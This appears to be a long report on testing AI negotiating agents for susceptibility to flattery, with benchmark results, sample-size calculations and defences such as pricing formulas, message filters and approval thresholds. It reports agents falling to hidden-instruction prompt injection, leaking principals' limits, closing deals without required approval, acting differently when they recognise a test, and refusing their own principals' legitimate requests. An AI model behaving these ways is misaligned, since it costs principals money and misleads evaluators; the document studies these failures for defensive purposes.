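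Rapport may also take longer than one sale to build. To test this, testers could have the agent negotiate several contract renewals with the same supplier, keeping notes between them as it would at work. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest that warmth might bring little at first and more as trust grows. They also propose a switch from warm to dominant, which a script can make at the same point every time.

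### What to record

Negotiations over different products need a common scale. Oh and colleagues measure the buyer's surplus as a share of the available gains. With the seller's reservation value in place of their production cost, the formula is:

buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At $78, the microphone buyer gets (100 − 78) ÷ (100 − 60), or 55% of the zone of possible agreement. At $84, the buyer's share is 40%, so the warmth effect is 15 percentage points.

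Oh and colleagues also measure how far the buyer brings the price down from the seller's opening offer. This measure is less useful to a principal, because a seller can inflate it by opening high. Paying $84 for a microphone looks better if the seller first asked for $120 instead of $96, but the buyer pays the same.

*TERMS-Bench* shows why a high deal rate can be misleading. It reports the deal rate and the surplus per deal separately, and a test of warmth should do the same. The table gives the results for three of its 13 models in negotiations where a deal was possible, with surplus measured as a share of the zone.

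| Model | Deal rate | Surplus per deal | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Doubao closed the most deals but earned much less from them than Claude did. *TERMS-Bench* also records how well the agent guesses the other side's limit, urgency and stance, how often it breaks the rules, and how often it agrees to a deal when no price suits both sides. A test of flattery needs some of these cases, because a charming seller might persuade an agent to accept a loss.

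A test should count disclosures separately. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) counts a limit as disclosed only when an agent states the figure together with words such as "the lowest we can accept", so an ordinary bid that happens to equal the limit doesn't count. But this rule misses hints. Li and Shi give the example of a car seller's agent that tells the buyer "she seems pretty motivated", which weakens the seller's position without revealing a number. The leakage score used by Huang and colleagues can catch such hints because it depends on what an opponent could work out. They average four attempts, since a single attempt might succeed or fail by luck.

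Breaches of authority are easier to count because a program can check whether the agent accepted a price above its limit or made a commitment without the required approval.

The test should also record when the agent refuses reasonable requests, because an agent that refuses everything will seem resistant to flattery and rapport. Li and Shi tested 13 models and found three that failed mainly by refusing too broadly, turning down legitimate requests from their own principals. They list flattery among the tactics a counterparty might use, but don't report its effect separately.

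Researchers often use another AI model to judge these outcomes, and they need to check its verdicts against people's. The judge used by Sadab and colleagues was off by an average of 22 cents on randomly chosen replies, but by $2.41 on a larger sample that deliberately included many difficult ones. Li and Shi report that three AI judges agreed on all 60 conversations tested, but they had chosen conversations with a clear verdict. Because all three judges were models, they could also have made the same mistakes.

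The check should cover warm and neutral conversations separately, because an AI judge that mistakes friendly refusals for concessions would make the agent appear susceptible to warmth when it isn't. It is safer to have the agent enter each price and acceptance in a fixed format that a program can read, and to use the AI judge only for what a program can't detect.

### A worked example: SovereignNegotiation-Bench

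Liu's test suite, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, follows much of this design. Agents negotiate refunds, hospital bills, rents and second-hand sales for a simulated person. The main test has 205 situations, each in seven versions. The agent's prompt is the same in all seven, and only the counterparty's tactic changes. Each of the 17 open-weight models tested therefore goes through 1,435 negotiations.

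In the control version, the counterparty is cooperative. Each time the agent rejects an offer or makes a counteroffer, the counterparty moves a fixed fraction of the way from its last offer to its private limit. In four of the tactics, it concedes on the same schedule and changes only its language. It asks for private information on a pretext, falsely says an offer is about to expire, hides an instruction to the agent in its message, or invents a rule that limits what it can offer. The other two tactics, lowball offers and stonewalling, change how the counterparty bargains.

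Liu's main measure is faithful success, which requires the agent to reach an acceptable deal if one exists and walk away if none does, without breaking its limit, exceeding its authority or revealing protected information. The table shows averages over the 17 models, with changes in percentage points.

| Tactic | Faithful success | Change from control | Change in breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative control | 38% | – | – |
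| Request for private information | 35% | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | 37% | 0 | +1 |
| Hidden instruction | 25% | −12 | +16 |
| Invented rule | 38% | +1 | 0 |
| Lowball offers | 30% | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | 29% | −9 | +3 |

Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, did far more damage than the other changes in language. False urgency and invented rules made no clear difference.

The averages understate how much these tactics hurt better agents, because four of the models succeeded in fewer than 10% of the control negotiations and their success rates could not fall much further. Hidden instructions cut Gemma-4-12B's success rate from 71% to 38%, but Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B's only from 7% to 5%. A test of flattery would also understate the effect if its averages included agents that fail whatever the seller writes.

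None of the seven tactics is flattery. One of Liu's published prompts calls for a "warm and chatty" counterparty message, but the same message asks how much a patient has in savings. If the agent answered, the cause might be the request rather than the tone. Liu could add flattery fairly easily by keeping the control's offers and changing only the messages. The results would still cover only open-weight models of moderate size, most of them with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

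Liu also measured how much surplus an agent loses when its principal's limit leaks. In this forced-disclosure test, the program added a sentence stating the limit to the agent's first message. Only the counterparty saw the added sentence, and it then offered exactly the limit and refused to improve on it. On Liu's scale, a surplus of 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. A simple rule-based agent's surplus fell from 0.70 to 0.

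Liu repeated the test with two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In negotiations where the agent reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and had not leaked the limit on its own, Gemma lost 0.30 and Qwen lost 0.32 when the sentence was added. Across all negotiations, the losses were smaller, at 0.21 and 0.12, partly because up to 42% of the original runs already contained a leak.

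These figures give a rough estimate of the loss from disclosures that a fixed script can't exploit. Suppose small talk makes an agent reveal its limit in an extra 5% of negotiations, and the agent loses 0.30 each time. The average loss is then 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is close to a worst case, because Liu's counterparty always exploits what it learns, and real counterparties sometimes don't.

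### Tone in TERMS-Bench

*TERMS-Bench* comes closer to testing warmth. Some of its counterparties come in pairs that follow the same pricing rules. One sounds polite or tense depending on its bargaining stance and hints at whether it will concede, hold firm or apply pressure, while the other always sounds neutral and gives no hints. A program chooses the price before GPT-5.2 writes the message, so the wording can't change the offer.

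All 13 models earned less from the expressive counterparties. The loss was 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the zone in the main results, but an appendix lists 7.2 points for GPT-5.5. For nine models, chance would not easily explain the loss. The losses are surprising because the expressive messages contained useful clues about how the other side would bargain.

*TERMS-Bench* attributes the losses partly to warm messages that make agents concede too much, but the comparison combines warm and tense messages, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Making every message polite while keeping the stance and pricing rules fixed would isolate the effect of warmth.

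The loss shrank for all eleven models that took a second version of the test, which used real Amazon products. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 6.3 points to 2.1. The agents could see each product's usual price in this version, which may have made them rely less on tone. A company should therefore give its agent the same market information in the test as it would have in real negotiations. Otherwise, the company may find a weakness that rarely matters in practice or miss one that does.

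### How many negotiations a test needs

A small warmth effect can disappear in the ordinary variation between negotiations. To compare two averages, researchers need roughly this many negotiations in each condition:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much the surplus varies between negotiations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size, at 80%.

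If surplus has a standard deviation of 15 points ($6 in the microphone sale) and the principal wants to detect a warmth effect of 3 points ($1.20), the test needs 2 × 7.84 × (15 ÷ 3)² = 392 negotiations with warm wording and another 392 with neutral wording. Detecting an effect of 1.5 points would take four times as many negotiations.

The same 784 negotiations can test all four warm ingredients, because each is present in half of them. But running four tests instead of one raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19%. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance and rerun any surprising result on new negotiations.

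The number of negotiations needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. The margins of error in *TERMS-Bench* imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, at which detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,090 negotiations per condition. Researchers can need fewer negotiations if they run each product and set of limits once with warm wording and once with neutral wording, then compare the two results directly. With a correlation of 0.5 between the matched results, 196 pairs would give the same precision as 392 unmatched negotiations per condition.

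Many published experiments are too small to detect such effects in a single setting. Liang and Xu ran the main part of their supply-chain experiment 15 times for each combination of model and conditions. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of two groups of 15 can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. They could combine groups to study broad patterns across their 2,160 negotiations, but a principal usually wants to know about one particular agent.

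Repeated negotiations add less information than new ones, because results with the same supplier tend to be similar. The number of negotiations must grow by this factor:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of negotiations with each supplier, and r is the correlation between their results. With five renewals per supplier and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the test needs 1,176 negotiations per condition instead of 392. For a similar reason, thousands of runs with one microphone and one compliment would reveal little about other products or messages.

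Comparing agents with people takes even more data. Agents' extra susceptibility is the effect of warmth on agents minus its effect on people, so the estimate depends on four averages, each with its own random error. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 784 negotiations in each of the four cells, or 3,136 in total, half of which need a human participant. This expense may help explain why researchers haven't yet run the comparison.

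Detecting rare failures also requires large samples. It takes about 680 negotiations per condition to detect an increase in disclosures from 10% to 15%, and about 2,300 to detect an increase in breaches of authority from 1% to 2%. If an agent commits no breaches in 392 negotiations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

### Showing that warmth makes no difference

A company that wants to claim flattery doesn't work on its agent needs an equivalence test, like the one Sadab and colleagues ran on their two kinds of appeal. Failing to find an effect isn't enough to support that claim.

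The principal first chooses the largest effect it could ignore, such as 3 points in either direction. Researchers then run two tests, one for whether the true effect is below +3 and one for whether it is above −3. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

Suppose a test finds a warmth effect of 0.5 points, again with a standard deviation of 15. With 50 negotiations per condition, the 90% interval runs from about −4.4 to 5.4. The result isn't statistically significant, but the true effect could still be large enough to matter. With 392 per condition, the interval runs from −1.3 to 2.3, so the company can reasonably say that any effect is too small to matter. If the true effect is zero, the test needs about 428 negotiations per condition to have an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion.

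Researchers must decide how large an effect they want to rule out before they see the results, because choosing that limit afterwards could let them get either answer. For example, Sadab and colleagues could rule out effects larger than their limit of 0.2 standard deviations, but not effects larger than 0.15.

An average near zero can also result from effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Sadab and colleagues therefore checked whether changing the appeal helped some requesters and hurt others, and found no more variation between requesters than chance would produce. A flattery test should compare individual messages in the same way, since a supplier can keep using whichever one works best.

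### A quicker screening test

A company choosing between many agents can start with a simpler test. Sadab and colleagues suggest giving each agent a plausible opening request and recording whether it concedes anything in its first reply. In a random sample of 20 games per agent, the rate of first-turn refusals correlated at −0.74 with losses in the agent's other games. With five games per agent, the correlation was −0.65, and 40 games worked no better than 20.

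The opening requests in those games came from many different agents, and the researchers haven't tested any one fixed request. A buyer's agent also shouldn't aim to refuse everything. A better screening test would have a friendly seller open at $96 and record whether the agent accepts, reveals its limit or makes a sensible counteroffer.

Testing an agent with friendly openings can show whether it gives way immediately, but can't rule out that it would soften after ten friendly messages. Unless half of the openings are neutral, the test also can't distinguish susceptibility to warmth from general weakness in negotiation. Even then, 20 friendly and 20 neutral negotiations could reliably detect a warmth effect only if it were about 13 points or more.

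### Agents that recognise a test

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A seller with no history who lowers his price by exactly $6 each time may look artificial. If the agent becomes equally careful in the warm and neutral conditions, it will seem a better negotiator than it is, but the difference between the conditions may remain. If extravagant praise reveals the test, the agent will be careful only when the seller flatters it, and the measured effect of warmth will be unreliable.

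Basing the script on real negotiations makes this less likely. The messages can keep real suppliers' typing errors, delays and awkward questions. Private scripts are also safer than public ones, because future models may learn from published material. Liu, for example, plans to release all of SovereignNegotiation-Bench's scenarios and conversations. Researchers can also search the agent's reasoning for mentions of being tested and compare how often they appear in the warm and neutral conditions, though an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

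The company can also check the agent's real negotiations by having people rate how friendly each supplier was and comparing the ratings with the terms the agent accepted. This comparison can't measure the effect of warmth, because friendly suppliers may also make different offers. But if an agent that seemed immune in the test regularly accepts worse terms from friendly suppliers than from others who made similar offers, the company should doubt the test.

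## Defences and what they cost

A defence can make an agent immune to flattery and still lose its principal money. In the microphone example, a flattering seller got the buyer's agent to pay $84 instead of $78, which cut the buyer's surplus from $22 to $16. Suppose the buyer then gives the agent stricter instructions. It holds out for $78 whatever the seller's tone, but 40% of its negotiations collapse. The buyer's expected surplus is then 0.6 × $22 = $13.20 with warm and neutral sellers alike. This eliminates the warmth effect but leaves the buyer with less than the $16 it got when the flattery worked.

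This defence raises the agent's average earnings against a flatterer only if the agent still closes more than 16 ÷ 22, or 73%, of its deals. If only half of the sellers use flattery, an undefended agent earns $19 on average, and a defended one has to close more than 86% to beat that. Testers should therefore run warm and neutral negotiations with and without a defence, and compare expected surplus as well as the warmth effect. No published study seems to have done this for flattery. Most of the evidence on defences comes from studies of begging, prompt injection or ordinary bargaining.

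### Telling the agent what the flattery is for

The easiest defence is to add a few lines to the system prompt, such as "The supplier may praise you or make small talk to get a higher price. Be polite, but do not improve your offer unless the supplier improves theirs or gives you new information you can check."

The first sentence names the motive as well as the tactic because that mattered in research on people. In Campbell and Kirmani's work, busy customers grew more suspicious after thinking about ulterior motives, but not after thinking about persuasion in general. The second sentence is an instruction on how to act, because a model can recognise flattery and still give in to it.

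There is little evidence that such instructions work. In Sadab and colleagues' fundraising tournament, holders who used more words of resistance in their private reasoning tended to give away less money, with a correlation of −0.61 across agents. But no one had told these holders to look out for persuasion, so the result doesn't show what a warning would add. Liu changed one model's prompt in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, but this did not substantially raise the share of negotiations in which the agent got the right outcome without breaching a duty.

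Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also suggests that instructions have limited power. Agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic employees, and when the company re-ran the market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the rest were told to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, to the more powerful Opus raised the score six times as much. However, these instructions set the agent's own style, and a warning about the other side's tactics might have more effect.

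A warning can also make an agent too suspicious. When Li and Shi told agents to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, some agents refused requests from their own principals. Liu describes their results as a trade-off in which prompting and training made agents leak less but refuse more. A wary agent might also miss a real concession inside a friendly sentence, such as the offer of a $15 stand in "I've enjoyed this, so I'll include the stand for free."

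### Choosing or training an agent that declines early

A company can instead pick a model that seldom gives anything away in its first reply, or train one to do the same. Training on refusals nearly eliminated a small model's losses in the fundraising game, where keeping all the money was the best result.

Refusing to concede can be ruinous in a negotiation. Liu tested a rule-based agent that never conceded, and its counterparties walked away in 97% of scenarios. It succeeded in only 13%, mostly those where no acceptable deal existed. The exact walkaway rate depends on how many unrealistic proposals it took to make Liu's counterparties leave. An agent that took the first offer did no better, accepting terms worse than its principal's limit in 99% of scenarios.

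A third rule-based agent shared useful evidence, kept its limit private, challenged supposedly final offers and asked its principal before accepting a borderline deal. It succeeded in 92% of scenarios. Liu wrote it knowing how the test worked, so its score would be hard for a real agent to match, but it is a better example for training than an agent that just says no. The training examples should include good offers to accept as well as poor ones to decline.

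Reinforcement learning can teach both. The model negotiates many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to good results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as a buyer this way and tested it against sellers with difficult personalities. Against a seller who begged for a higher price, it earned an average reward of 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4. Against an insulting seller, the averages were 0.499 and 0.126.

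None of the sellers used flattery. The trained buyer had also practised this kind of bargaining, which may have made it a better negotiator in general rather than more resistant to emotional appeals. Comparing its results against begging sellers with its results against neutral ones would help distinguish these explanations.

Training can also have side effects. Anthropic removed some of its training in resisting adversarial agents because it led to dishonesty. Later training for another purpose can also undo the protection. Qwen3-8B became far more generous after Sadab and colleagues trained it to persuade, and they point out that an ordinary safety test would have missed the change. Such tests check whether a model complies with harmful requests, and asking for a donation is not harmful. A company should therefore repeat its negotiation tests whenever it retrains or replaces the model.

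### Letting a formula set the price

A program can set every price without reading what the counterparty writes. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described rules for this in 1998, long before language models could haggle. A simplified version for a buyer depends only on time:

offer = min + (max − min) × (t ÷ T)^(1/b)

Here min is the buyer's lowest offer, max is the most it will offer, t is the current round and T is the final round. The constant b controls how early the buyer concedes.

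Suppose min is $60, max is $100, there are 10 rounds and b is 0.5. In round 5, half of the time has passed. The exponent is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the buyer has conceded 0.5² = 0.25 of the $40 range, and its offer is $60 + $10 = $70. The offer is the same whether the seller has just praised or insulted the agent's judgement, because neither is an input to the formula.

| Round | b = 0.5 (holds firm early) | b = 1 (concedes steadily) | b = 2 (concedes early) |
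|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $61.60 | $68.00 | $77.89 |
| 5 | $70.00 | $80.00 | $88.28 |
| 8 | $85.60 | $92.00 | $95.78 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The buyer accepts the seller's price once it is no higher than the buyer's own next offer. If the seller comes down to $78 and stays there, a buyer with b = 0.5 accepts in round 7, when its own offer would have been $79.60. If the seller instead leaves after round 4, the buyer loses a deal that would have been worth $22 to it.

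*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) applies this idea to freight brokers, which hire trucking companies to carry loads. A formula sets every rate, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the number into words. The pricing program never processes the truckers' messages, so compliments and hidden instructions cannot change its offer.

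The researchers tested several versions on simulated loads and truckers, with market prices that shifted during the talks. The table shows the results of 21,000 negotiations per version. Savings are the share the broker kept of the range between the lowest and highest allowed rates. The last column, calculated from the other two, counts each failed negotiation as zero.

| Rule | Deals reached | Savings per deal | Average savings |
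|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.6 | 66.0% | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| b = 1 | 68.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| b = 2 | 72.3% | 63.6% | 46.0% |
| b adjusted to each load | 65.1% | 69.0% | 44.9% |

Holding firm saved more per deal but lost more deals, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Nguyen and colleagues propose a version that sets b to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target rate. With a 1% gap, b is 3 and the broker gives way quickly, since it has little to gain by haggling. With a 7.5% gap, b is 0.4 and it holds out. This version did slightly worse on average savings, but it never went back on an offer when the target changed. The three fixed versions sometimes did, which truckers may take as bad faith.

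Nguyen and colleagues also compared their formula with an openly available language model, GPT-OSS 20B, that chose its own prices. The formula reached a deal in 64.4% of negotiations and the model in 69.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they reached a deal, the formula saved an average of 69.0% of the range and the model 64.2%. If failed negotiations are counted as zero savings, both averaged about 44% to 45%.

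The formula did poorly with stubborn truckers, closing deals with only 4.4% of those who barely moved from their opening price, compared with 32.9% for the model. But this gap partly reflects the settings. The formula aimed for the middle of the range, while these truckers left unless the broker had covered 60% of it by round 8. The model could go higher, and its prompt included a warning that losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate. A formula with a higher target would probably have closed more of these deals, at a higher price.

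None of the truckers varied their tone, so the experiment measured the cost of taking pricing away from the model but not how well this protects against charm. The design itself provides that protection, as long as the conversation can't influence prices in some other way. For example, if a language model chooses b or the target after reading the supplier's emails, flattery can still affect the price through those settings.

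Counting rounds can also let small talk affect the buyer's offer again. If the program counts every message as a round, a seller who chats about the weather for two messages moves the buyer from round 5 to round 7 and its offer from $70 to $79.60. The program should count only messages in which the seller makes a new offer, with a separate time limit to keep the talks from going on forever.

Even then, a patient seller can exploit a buyer that concedes on schedule. When simulated truckers conceded steadily, the broker's adjusted formula saved 81.3% of the range. When they conceded little until after round 7, it saved 66.6%, though it still reached a deal every time. The formula is also harder to use when a contract covers delivery dates and warranties as well as price, because someone must decide what each term is worth. Nguyen and colleagues leave such negotiations for future work.

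### Friendly wording with firm prices

Once a program has set the price, the language model can write as warmly as the principal likes without changing the offer. If the program sets $70, a buyer's agent can answer a compliment with "Thank you, I've enjoyed this too. I can offer $70."

This works because the seller uses the price to judge whether the deal is worth accepting, and the tone to judge whether the agent is still interested and worth more of his time. A curt "No. $70." may sound like the end of the conversation even if the agent is ready to offer $79.60 two rounds later. In the MIT competition, opponents routinely walked away from the most ruthless agent, and warm agents reached more deals. A company that makes its agent cold towards everyone to protect it from flatterers may lose good deals with suppliers who were only being polite.

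The agent doesn't need to gush, though. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, iPhone sellers gave a warm buyer a slightly smaller discount than a firm one, perhaps because the warm messages sounded needy. Ordinary courtesy that doesn't sound desperate is probably safer when a human is selling and price is the only issue. An agent should also avoid phrases that suggest a concession is coming, such as "I'm sure we can find a way", if it isn't about to make one.

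### Filtering what the agent reads

A principal who wants a language model to choose the terms can still control what reaches it. A separate program or model first reduces each incoming message to a fixed form. Suppose a seller writes, "You clearly know your microphones! For you, I can do $84, and I've already had $95 from someone else." The negotiating model would receive something like this:

| Field | Content |
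|---|---|
| Price | $84 |
| New terms | None |
| Factual claims | Rival offer of $95 (unverified) |
| Questions | None |

The filter removes the praise, keeps the claim about a rival bid, and labels the claim as unchecked. Without the label, the filter could make a false claim look more reliable than it did in the original message.

How filtering would affect prices is unclear. Removing free text helped some buyers and hurt others in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and it made little difference in the house sale run by Shah and colleagues. The removed text was not flattery in either case, so a company would have to test a filter on its own agent.

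A filter can make mistakes. If it is a language model, the counterparty can try to charm or trick it too, although the filter can do less damage because it can only fill in a form. The company should keep the original messages and have a person compare a sample of them with the forms.

The filter's main drawback is lost information. Small talk led Nadler's law students to share more of their priorities, and a supplier may first mention his priorities while chatting. The form should therefore have a field for what the other side wants. But that field can also lead an agent to concede too much. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested often gave the other side what it wanted and got nothing in return, even when they read its wishes in a plain list, so a filter would not have protected them.

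### Keeping the limit away from the agent

An agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know, so a company can store the limit in a separate program that reports only whether the agent may accept a particular offer. In Liu's main test, where the agents knew their principal's limit, the 17 models disclosed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

The offers can still give the limit away. If a seller knows that the buyer uses the time-based formula with a $60 minimum, 10 rounds and b = 0.5, a single offer of $70 in round 5 is enough to work it out:

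max = 60 + (70 − 60) ÷ 0.25 = $100

The freight system reduces this risk because its formula works toward a target rate and uses the true maximum only as a ceiling. A microphone buyer who aimed for $85 would reveal $85 instead of $100. Varying b from one negotiation to the next would make even the target harder to calculate.

Hiding the limit has drawbacks too. An agent that doesn't know what its principal can afford may waste rounds on hopeless proposals or walk away from a deal the principal would have taken. It also can't judge whether a longer warranty makes up for a higher price, unless the program can score whole packages. And a hidden limit would not have stopped the $84 deal.

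### An information fiduciary between the parties

If both sides tell a neutral third party what they want, they can find useful trades without revealing their priorities to each other. Legal scholars call such a third party an information fiduciary because it has a duty not to use or pass on what each side tells it in ways that harm that side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko of Stanford tested a language model in this role.

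In one experiment, 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs online. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had reached a deal, then proposed a revised agreement that took effect only if both accepted it. In the control group, the original deal stood.

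Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs, or 87%. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. The proposals mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also thought their agreement was fairer than the control group did.

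The fiduciary came in after the deal because revealing private information is less risky then. A buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, since the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is settled, she can mention the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment with the same pattern. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most, and 94% of winning suppliers recommended it after the auction, compared with 42% of bidders who could recommend it beforehand.

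For a principal worried about flattery, this timing is also the main weakness, because a charming seller has already got his higher price and the fiduciary almost never changed it. The fiduciary would help indirectly, because an agent that can leave the search for useful trades until later has less reason to discuss its principal's needs with a friendly supplier during the price talks.

The study also tested people rather than AI agents, and it didn't look at flattery. Yang and Nyarko note that the control group had no interview after the deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. They measured how people felt about the new terms rather than what the terms were worth. Disclosure after a deal could also be less safe between companies that deal with each other every year. If a buyer proposes faster delivery, the supplier may infer that the buyer is in a hurry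 and use that at the next renewal.

Both sides also have to trust the intermediary. Yang and Nyarko cite the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argue that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A language model acting as fiduciary might also favour whichever side was more pleasant in its interview. Requiring both parties to agree limits the damage, but it can't ensure they share the benefits equally.

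### Asking the principal and checking the log

Liu's test gives each agent two thresholds instead of one. For the microphone, the buyer could let the agent accept any price up to $75, require it to ask before accepting a price between $75 and $100, and forbid anything higher. The agent would then have to refer the flattering seller's price of $84 to the buyer, who hasn't been chatting with the seller and may know that a shop down the road charges $80.

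In Liu's main test, models agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. A program outside the model can block these actions, but it did not raise overall success much on the one model Liu tried it with, probably because blocking a bad agreement doesn't make the agent negotiate a good one.

The request for approval can also be misleading. Some agents in Liu's test could ask their principal to approve an amount the counterparty had never offered, so Liu's scoring checks for this. An agent charmed by the supplier might also describe him as flexible and a pleasure to deal with, which could sway the principal. The principal should see the offer as the program recorded it, next to the market price and the previous offers, without the agent's account of the conversation.

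In Liu's simulation, asking the manager for approval takes one turn. A real manager may take a day to reply, and the offer may have expired by then. If the agent asks too often, the manager may start approving everything. The agents Pan and colleagues tested gained nothing from a user who sent only stock replies. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic let agents close deals without approval, but said it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

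For smaller deals, a principal can check the record afterwards. A program can compare how much each side has moved and flag one-sided concessions. If a buyer's agent raises its bid from $66 to $76 while the seller drops from $84 to $83, the agent has given $10 and received $1. When a contract has several terms, the program can use the two quantities Cosentino and colleagues calculated, and flag offers in which the agent concedes a lot and gains nothing on its own priorities.

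The program should do this calculation itself, because making agents state each trade before an offer did not improve the deals in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment. A counterparty could pass a crude check by conceding $1 each time, so the program should compare the size of the concessions. It also needs to allow for the time-based formula, which raises the buyer's offer on schedule even if the seller has conceded nothing.

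One-sided concessions are sometimes worth making. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule that copied the trucker's concessions but occasionally gave a little extra when talks had stalled. It reached a deal with 26.1% of the stubborn truckers, compared with 4.6% for their own formula. A system that blocked every unreturned concession would have lost many of those deals, so flagging such concessions for review makes more sense. A single flag means little, but a supplier flagged month after month deserves a closer look.

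### What an agent owes each side

These defences depend on the agent's job. Under American agency law, a human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority the principal has given, and keep the principal's confidences. Liu checks an AI agent's negotiations against these duties and against candour and diligence, which Liu scores separately. Of the agreements the 17 models reached, 48% breached at least one duty.

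Most losses to flattery would not show up in that figure, because Liu counts a breach of loyalty only when the agent accepts terms worse than the principal's limit. Liu reports surplus separately. If a charming seller talked a buyer's agent up from $78 to $84, the agent would have kept within its authority and revealed nothing. A human agent might face a stricter standard. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers point out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and suggest that AI agents may need something like a broker's licensing exam. They would add a test of whether the agent has understood its client. In *Project Swap*, after a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

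The law is unsettled on whether AI agents, or the companies behind them, owe such duties. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a framework written for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, proposes a way to test loyalty by observing what agents do. The initiative also examined AI providers' terms of service in April 2026. The consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not expressly deny that the provider was the customer's agent or fiduciary, but some terms for business customers did, and a company that buys a procurement agent is a business customer.

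In its April report on *Project Deal*, Anthropic wrote that the legal and policy frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". Colliander, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company has consulted law firms and wants to learn from them how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. It has also explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company wants agents to be wary of other AIs without becoming "paranoid". These details come from unnamed people close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

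A signed mandate could set in advance how generous an agent may be. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some of the more cooperative agents in the book market knowingly accepted books that their owners ranked lower so that everyone would get one. They had been instructed to care about the other participants, so this was not disloyal. A procurement agent that made a similar sacrifice because a supplier had been pleasant would be giving away its principal's money without permission.

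However, writing rules for an agent doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, says that Claude may not always live up to them. If a mandate forbids the agent to pay more than $75 without approval, a program still has to enforce that limit.

The agent owes the supplier much less than it owes its principal, but it owes him honesty. Liu's duty of candour rules out false factual claims on the principal's behalf, so a buyer's agent shouldn't invent a rival offer or pretend that $70 is all its principal can pay. It can decline to reveal the limit. It can also thank the supplier for his kind words out of ordinary politeness, as long as it doesn't hint at a concession it has no authority to make.
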